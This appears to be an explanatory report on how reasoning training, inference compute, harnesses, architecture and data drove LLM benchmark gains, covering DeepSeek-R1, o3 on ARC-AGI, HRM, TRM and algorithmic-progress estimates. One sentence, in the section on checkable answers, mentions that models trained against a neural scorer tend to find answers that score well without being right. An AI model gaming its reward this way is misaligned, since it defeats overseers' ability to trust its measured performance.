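Agents can still benefit from more compute within a single attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., June 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested leading models from 2025 and early 2026 with much larger token budgets than usual and allowed repeated submissions. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

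The table gives results for four other benchmarks, averaged over six models. The first column is the gain from raising the budget beyond the usual maximum. The other two compare one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that share the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Gain from a larger budget, in points | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
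| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (work in a terminal) | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The gains in the last two rows are small partly because the usual budgets were already large, at about 7 million and 16 million tokens. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

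These scores are closer to coverage than to accuracy, because a task counted as solved if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not. Giving this feedback requires knowing the right answers, which people who ask a model a question usually don't.

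Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Their developers had trained them to reason at length, so they could already try an approach, check it and start again within a single attempt.

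## Reasoning models and ARC-AGI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and explained how it had trained the model. Both models write long chains of thought, in which they can check their work and change their approach. They are hard to classify as either architecture changes or process improvements, because DeepSeek kept the architecture of an existing model and changed its weights, and the largest gains appear when the trained model writes at length.

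### Training on checkable answers

OpenAI published o1's results but few details of its training. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chains of thought. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose smoothly both with more of this training and with more computing time per problem.

DeepSeek gave a much fuller account. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a first model, R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. That model had learned only to predict text. Training then repeated a loop:

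1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, with its reasoning before each answer.
2. A program checks the final answers, by comparing them with known solutions or by running code against tests. An answer earns one reward for being right and another for using the required format.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
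4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage. The team's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), defines it for answer i as

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If every answer has the right format, so that only correctness matters, a group of 16 gives these values:

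| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | none | none |

A rare success therefore has a large effect. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so nobody has to grade individual steps. However, the update also reinforces any bad steps in an answer that happens to be correct. The full rule limits how much one update can change a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

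When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from that group. If a model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups will contain a correct answer. The method therefore relies on a starting model that already succeeds some of the time, as Millidge argued when he gave better data much of the credit. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned from those models indirectly. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning created new ability or only brought out ability the model already had.

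### R1-Zero's scores

Training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its answers grew steadily longer, although training did not reward length. They increasingly included checks and alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

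For the first 8,200 updates, R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per answer. DeepSeek then doubled the limit, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both accuracy and answer length jumped when it did. The learning method and the architecture stayed the same, which suggests that the old limit had constrained the model's performance. But training continued after the change, so testing one fixed set of weights at several lengths would have been a cleaner experiment.

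R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in several stages, alternating between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. The table gives scores on AIME, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), IF-Eval (following instructions) and ArenaHard (the quality of general replies, judged by another model).

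| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After fine-tuning on reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, after further reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

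The finished R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero at AIME and somewhat worse at science questions. The extra stages mainly made it better at following instructions and general conversation. A few thousand examples of long reasoning were enough for 59.0% on AIME (second row), compared with 15.6% for the base model. A model can therefore learn to reason at length without reinforcement learning, although somebody has to produce good examples first.

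The method worked best where a program could check the answers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score reasoning tasks, because during long training runs the model tends to find answers that score well without being right. For writing and other tasks with no reliable check, it used human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because tests are slow to run, and R1 improved little over DeepSeek's ordinary model on software engineering benchmarks.

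### Training and deliberation together

A full test of what made reasoning models better would need four measurements: the original model with short answers, the original model with long ones, and the same two for the trained model. OpenAI's results for o1 and GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, come fairly close. They include a majority vote over 64 answers, which gives the older model much more inference compute without changing its weights:

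| Test | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, 64 votes | o1, one answer | o1, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond | 40.2% | 43.0% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Physics questions in GPQA Diamond | 59.5% | 68.6% | 92.8% | 94.2% |

On AIME, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points, while o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o when each model gave one answer. Extra inference compute used this way therefore helped GPT-4o little. But voting is a weak substitute for one long chain of thought because separate attempts cannot build on one another. OpenAI did not publish the length of o1's answers, so the two models may have used very different amounts of compute. OpenAI's text also gives a different AIME score for GPT-4o, 12%, but the discrepancy is small compared with the gap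 between the models.

Training also changed which process improvements were useful. Solved examples in the prompt had helped GPT-3 considerably, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they consistently made R1 perform worse, and DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem without examples. A prompting method can therefore help with one set of weights and hurt with another, even when the architecture is the same.

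AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from its own search, and it kept much of the benefit when it played without searching. It is harder to tell how much of the benefit a reasoning model keeps when it answers briefly, and two attempts to measure this gave different results.

### Epoch AI's tenfold estimate

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model, and divided that by the amount used for the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

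This gave o1 a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Users can turn its extended thinking on or off, which allows the same weights to be tested both ways. Assuming that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, they found that training and extended thinking contributed about equally. Because these gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly gives a factor of about 3.2 for each.

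The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which Ho and Berg point out:

- Anthropic has not confirmed that the two Claude models differ only in reasoning training, and OpenAI's pairs are also partly guesses.
- Each curve rests on few models, whose training methods improved over the same years. Some of the benefit of those improvements counts as pretraining compute, which probably makes the gain from reasoning look too small.
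- A large enough pretraining run to match the best reasoning models might be impossible, because there is not enough text for it.
- The gain leaves out inference compute. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The gain from reasoning also depends on the benchmark. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and little on a creative writing test or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best. The tenfold figure is therefore a rough estimate for mathematics and science questions, and the gain on everyday work could be much smaller.

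Ho and Berg also suggest that the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison depends on the scale at which the Transformer is measured, since its advantage over the LSTM appears to grow with compute. Better estimates would need information that developers rarely release. In a later newsletter post, Epoch AI says there is too little public data on compute used after pretraining to estimate a reliable trend.

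### Toby Ord's division

The philosopher Toby Ord reanalyzed the Claude data in October 2025. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ho and Berg's figure for training included some of the benefit of longer answers. Ord corrected for this in three steps:

1. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a line through the results for different thinking budgets.
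2. He read off what the line predicted for answers as short as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The difference between this prediction and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training at equal length.
3. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

The first three columns of figures below are his. The last is a recalculation, explained after the table.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in points | Further gain from longer answers, in points | Length's share of the total | Length's share, averaged over both orders |
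|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 31% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 46% |

Ord concluded that most of the benefit came from using more tokens, which a developer pays for again with every answer. His correction for length is clearly better than the even split, but he used the same uncertain pair of models and only three benchmarks. A straight line also cannot fit scores near 0% or 100%, though he found that training still accounted for the smaller part of the benefit when he used an S-shaped curve.

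Ord's shares also depend on the order of the steps, and he counted training first and length second. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had instead received the longer budget first and gained nothing from it, the entire improvement would have been credited to training. In the last column, which averages the two orders as Shapley values do, training gets more than half the credit on every benchmark.

That assumption is extreme, because ordinary models gain something from chains of thought and voting. The share that should be credited to length probably lies between the values in the last two columns. Measuring Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score when it has to write answers 30 times as long would settle the question.

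Ord's figures are still useful for predicting costs. Training made the long answers worthwhile, but a user who limits the model to short answers gets only the 4 to 9 point gain found at equal length.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles and o3

Mathematics benchmarks test knowledge as well as reasoning. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to depend less on knowledge. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize keeps some puzzles off the internet for testing. People find most of the puzzles easy, but on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize described o1's scores as modest.

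In December 2024, OpenAI had an early version of its next reasoning model, o3, tested at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 unpublished puzzles, with costs that it later revised:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
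| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sampled answer, so the additional compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Using 172 times the compute halved the failures and added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. With only six samples, o3 was already about 70 points ahead of GPT-4o. That lead must have come mainly from how OpenAI trained o3 and what it did within each long answer.

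OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize did not test a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with no direct training on the puzzles and less inference compute. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting. On its high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. The lower scores could reflect any of these differences, or the further training that prepared the model for products.

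Chollet wrote that the December result "proves that architecture is everything", meaning that enlarging the GPT models of 2019 to 2023 would not have produced such scores. But OpenAI had not described o3's architecture. Chollet speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of thought and used another model to evaluate them, which would be a process improvement. R1 made a similar jump in mathematics with the same architecture as its base model, so o3's scores are not evidence for a new network structure. They do suggest that the older way of training and using these models produced very slow progress on the puzzles.

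Approaches other than o3 could also score well. Brute-force search through simple programs had reached up to 50% years earlier, and ARC Prize noted that a large combination of low-cost competition entries could score 81% on another hidden set. In March 2025, ARC Prize introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which the released o3 scored under 3%.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a much smaller network that seemed to offer better evidence that architecture changes improve capability. It had 27 million weights and scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its brain-inspired design pairs a slow module for planning with a fast one for details. An outer loop feeds the predicted grid back into the network to improve the answer.

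ARC Prize measured 32% on its unpublished puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. It then changed one part of the system at a time to see which ones mattered, as ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports:

- **The two modules.** An ordinary Transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM, without any tuning. HRM also used more compute, which may explain part of the difference.
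- **The outer loop.** Allowing one round of refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.
- **Training puzzles.** HRM trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will face, though not on their answers. Training on these alone, without 560 other puzzles, still gave 31%.
- **Altered copies.** The system rotates, flips and recolours each puzzle to produce more training examples. Using 300 copies per puzzle worked nearly as well as the 1,000 in the original design, and even 30 came within 4 points.

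The gains therefore came mostly from repeated refinement and from training on the test puzzles' own examples, and much less from the two-module architecture. Most of the benefit of refinement came from better weights learned during training, so it was not mainly a process improvement. ARC Prize trained one version with up to 16 passes and then allowed it only one pass per answer. It scored over 15 points higher than a version trained and tested with one pass. Extra passes at inference added a smaller gain.

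HRM also cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifying code it was not trained on, a limitation its score does not reflect. When it answers, it receives only the new grid and the code, not the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that code. o3, by contrast, could read an unfamiliar puzzle in its prompt.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces the two modules with one small network of 7 million weights. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and her paper won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025. TRM scored higher than HRM with a simpler network, which is further evidence against the two-module explanation.

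In December 2025, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy of TRM on 400 puzzles. The official procedure runs the network on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes a majority vote:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Official procedure | 40.00% |
| One unaltered copy, no vote | 29.25% |
| Official procedure with a blank or random identifying code | 0.00% |
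| Official procedure, answer taken after the first recursion step | 38.25% |
| Official procedure, answer taken after the fourth step | 40.50% |

Voting solved 43 more puzzles, while the three later recursion steps solved nine more. In use, the model therefore got most of its accuracy from a single step, and voting was the more valuable process improvement. Recursion may still have mattered in training, as it did for HRM, but these experiments did not include a network retrained without it. They also covered only one copy of the model, trained with four steps, whereas the strongest version in the original paper used six.

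The architecture did make the voting practical, because TRM predicts a whole grid at once, while a language model writes it token by token. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured 32 milliseconds per answer for TRM and 4.2 seconds, about 130 times as long, for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The Llama model also scored only about 2% after simple fine-tuning on the same kind of puzzles. They did not give it a chain of thought or any of the other methods that strong language-model entries use, so the comparison is better evidence about speed than about which design is better at reasoning.

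An even smaller system, CompressARC, reached 20% on ARC-AGI-1 with 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle's examples. Like HRM and TRM, it performs gradient descent as part of solving the test, while other systems finish it in advance. These three systems therefore have no clear boundary between training and inference.

### Refinement around large models

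Developers can build a refinement loop around a large language model without changing its weights. Typically, the model proposes a rule, a program tests that rule on the puzzle's example pairs, and the model uses the errors to propose a better one. ARC puzzles are well suited to this because the system can check a rule against the examples before submitting an answer.

ARC Prize's review of the year (2025) reports the effect of such a loop from the company Poetiq. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself, at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% with Poetiq's loop, at $31 per puzzle. The 23-point gain is a process improvement in the strict sense, but running the model with the loop cost 38 times as much. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% without such a loop, at $2.20 per puzzle.

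Some puzzles don't require long reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro solved one with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. The average cost per puzzle can therefore include a lot of spending on computation for puzzles that the model could already solve with less reasoning.

By this time the puzzles had also become more familiar to the models. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and believed that such exposure was improving models' results on both versions of the test. It could not tell how much the exposure helped or whether developers had intended it. Better data is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the rise in scores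 from year to year. It does not explain the difference made by Poetiq's loop, because the results with and without it came from the same trained model.

Johan Land's search system raised the ARC-AGI-2 score to 72.9% in February 2026, up from Poetiq's 54% two months earlier. Some of the gain may have come from newer underlying models rather than better search. Measuring the search's contribution would require running the same models without it, as ARC Prize had done with Gemini 3 Pro.

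### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the test replaced the fixed puzzles with interactive games. A player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, plan, and remember what happened earlier. ARC Prize designed the scoring to compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions, so a score is not simply the share of games completed.

To play a game, a language model needs a program around it, called a harness. The harness shows the model the state of the game and carries out its chosen actions. It also determines what stays in the model's input once the record of past moves becomes too long to keep in full. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's input.

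The same model produced both scores, so neither a new architecture nor further training can explain the 37-point difference. Astra evidently had abilities that it could not fully use with the standard harness. A plausible reason is that it lost track of information from earlier in a game, though the two scores alone cannot confirm this. The difference might have been larger on a harder test, because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement.

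Astra's training and the harness may depend on each other, as training and long answers do in o1, so the gap does not mean that context management is responsible for 37% of Astra's ability, or that the harness could play well with any model. If OpenAI trained Astra to work with these features, the standard harness removed something the model had learned to rely on, and another company's model might gain much less from them. The 62.7% is therefore the better figure for comparing Astra with other models, while the 99.9% is closer to what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's software. Running an older OpenAI model with both harnesses would help separate the two effects. If the older model gained little, the 99.9% would be due mostly to Astra's ability to use the context, and if it gained as much as Astra did, the harness would account for a larger share.

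## Estimates of how much each kind of change contributed

ARC Prize could isolate the effect of a harness because it ran the same model, GPT-6 Astra, with both harnesses. Past changes to language models can't be isolated this way, because architecture, training recipes, data and compute all changed over the same years. Researchers have either fitted statistical models to published results or retrained old designs at small scale and extrapolated. Estimates from the two approaches differ on how large the gains were, and even more on where they came from.

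### An eight-month halving

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their yardstick was how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which loss depends on the number of weights N and training tokens D, and added the calendar year Y:

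L = A / (N · e^(n(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D · e^(d(Y − Y₀)))^β

The rates n and d describe how quickly each weight and each token becomes more useful as methods improve. Training compute is proportional to the number of weights, N, times the number of tokens, D, so the two rates add up to the rate for compute. If the usefulness of each weight doubled every 24 months and that of each token every 12, the usefulness of each unit of compute would double every 8.

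The fitted formula implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. From 2014 to 2023, the halvings together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute developers actually used grew about a millionfold.

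Because these factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, so a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. On that scale, better methods account for 4.3 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 42%, and compute accounts for the other 58%.

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Later papers often quote the same figure for 2012 to 2023, but a halving every eight months would give a gain of more than 90,000-fold over those eleven years.

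Shapley values for pairs of models attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute. Better methods contributed about 41% of the improvement from a recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, but only 7% from an early Transformer to GPT-3. Their share fell because developers had started to increase compute much faster, so the fall does not show that methods stopped improving.

The formula cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because cleaner text makes each token more useful. It also assumes that a given year's methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Versions without that assumption fitted the data about equally well, so the published results cannot show whether that proportion grows with scale.

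### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula assumes every laboratory has the same methods in a given year. Some laboratories have better methods than others, and they can find this out from small experiments before deciding how much data to use. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, some of the improvement from methods is attributed to data, and the fit underestimates progress. The fit overestimates progress if laboratories with better methods use less data because they see less need for it. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

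Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is the effect of a year divided by β, so a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the whole estimate were off by that much, compute requirements would have halved every six years, and the total gain would be about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold.

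Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass. It concerns only the data term, and Anson Ho and colleagues attribute the low β to the size of the models in their dataset. But Ho later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

Other estimates from published results are just as uncertain. In the same post, Ho lists several that mostly come to a few-fold improvement per year, with error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. A common method is to look for a later model that matches an earlier one's performance with less compute. About a month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, which would imply an absurd 240-million-fold improvement per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports very wide ranges from direct comparisons of this kind, and it had too few starting models of different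 sizes to test whether the gains depend on scale.

### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped out its components one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the older choice needed:

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
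| AdamW optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | The position signal of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU unit function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The schedule of 2017 | under 1.05 |

The gains overlapped heavily. Reverting the normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule together should have reduced the gain by a factor of 3.55 but reduced it by only 1.33. Including the switch from an LSTM, the total gain at this scale was just a factor of 7.9. Multiplying by other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts (2), data (3) and better tokenization (1.6) raises the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

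Their explanation is that the largest gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of a dozen or more sizes, fitted a curve to each family, and extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget that a trend line for notable models gives for 2023. The gains at that budget are:

| Change | Gain | Factors of ten | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
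| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The Transformer's share is log 352 ÷ log 3,360, or 2.55 ÷ 3.53, which is about 72%. The Transformer and Chinchilla's rule together account for 88%. "Everything else" includes the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, so the remaining changes contribute a factor of only about 1.3.

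The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the gap, as could an error in their extrapolation. Commentaries on earlier versions of the paper cite totals above 20,000 for larger budgets or later years. Those totals do not match the table.

Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain as 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20% of their total on a logarithmic scale, compared with 72% here. Much of the disagreement probably comes from their formula, in which the Transformer lowers the loss by 4.6% at every scale. If the Transformer's advantage actually grows with compute, that formula would count part of it as general progress over time.

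### How the gain depends on compute

Chinchilla's rule shows this most clearly, because its gain follows from a formula. Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla loss formula as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
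| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The error in Kaplan's rule would have had little effect on models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. The larger figures assume that developers followed the rule, which is uncertain for many models.

The Transformer's advantage grows in a similar way. At 2017 budgets, the fitted curves give it a gain of about 77-fold over the LSTM when both divide their compute well between model size and data. At the 2023 budget, even an early Transformer design with a good division would have a gain of about 1,300-fold (352 × 3.7). The 17-fold difference required only larger training runs, with no further change to the network, so it is partly a gain from compute even though the table lists it under architecture.

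Forethought calculated the effect of holding compute constant, using totals from an earlier version of the paper. With growing compute budgets, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved only 155-fold, with most of that gain coming from the Transformer.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design but more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they are always 2 times as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero. Both rates are correct. The 63% figure helps explain why language models pulled so far ahead of LSTMs, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how quickly developers are finding better methods today.

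### Five orders of magnitude

All the large numbers in this reconstruction are extrapolated from very small networks. The final experiments took only three days on eight GPUs. According to Epoch AI's post on the earlier version, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the compute budgets of interest.

Small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the total over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and Chinchilla's rule still accounted for most of it, so the ranking of the causes is more reliable than the total.

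The networks in the experiment read only 128 tokens at a time, which probably favoured the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage in using context is greatest on long texts. The Transformer probably benefited from the years researchers have spent learning how to scale it. They have spent much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is also low for a leading model. GPT-3 used more than twenty times as much in 2020, and if the curves hold, the gain at its scale would be larger.

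### Mixture-of-experts

The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts is among the least certain numbers in the reconstruction. These models, which use only a few groups of their weights for each token, are hard to train and measure at small scale, so Gundlach and colleagues took a constant gain of 2 from published comparisons instead of testing it.

Forethought points to two papers with much larger estimates, a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP in one and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both, the advantage over an ordinary Transformer grew with compute, yet the higher estimate is for the smaller budget, so the size of the gain is still unclear.

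Replacing the 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800. The Transformer's share would fall from 72% to 63%, and mixture-of-experts would contribute 21%. The share from changes whose gains grow with scale would rise from 88% to 97%. With either figure, the switch to the Transformer and mixture-of-experts together make up more than 80%, not counting data, and both are architectural changes in the narrow sense.

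### The case for data

Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example was Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed nearly all of this gap to a larger training set that is much closer to the tasks people test. Developers spend heavily on such data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. He had no measurements of his own, and suggested training models with an old and a new recipe on both old and new data to test his claim.

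Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP:

| What changed | 2019 | 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | | | about 15 | 1.57 |

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement (log 12.0 compared with log 3.7). The yearly rate implies a combined gain of about 15, only a third of the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but the gains evidently don't multiply when converted into compute.

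These results are compatible with a 72% share for the Transformer, because the two experiments start from different baselines. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison doesn't include the switch from the LSTM. Patel and Han also found the best model size for every combination of recipe and data, which removes the gain from Chinchilla's rule. The experiments overlap only in the smaller changes to the Transformer, where Patel and Han measured 3.7 and Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.33. Patel and Han trained larger models, tested a longer list of changes and used a different metric, any of which could explain the difference.

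The choice of measure matters especially for data. Loss is an unfair measure when models train on different texts, because each model has an advantage on text like its training data. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which favor models trained on the kind of educational web pages selected for newer datasets. Training on the Pile, a more varied collection that includes patents, code and legal opinions, gave worse results on these benchmarks than training on OpenWebText, but it might well have given better results on a programming test.

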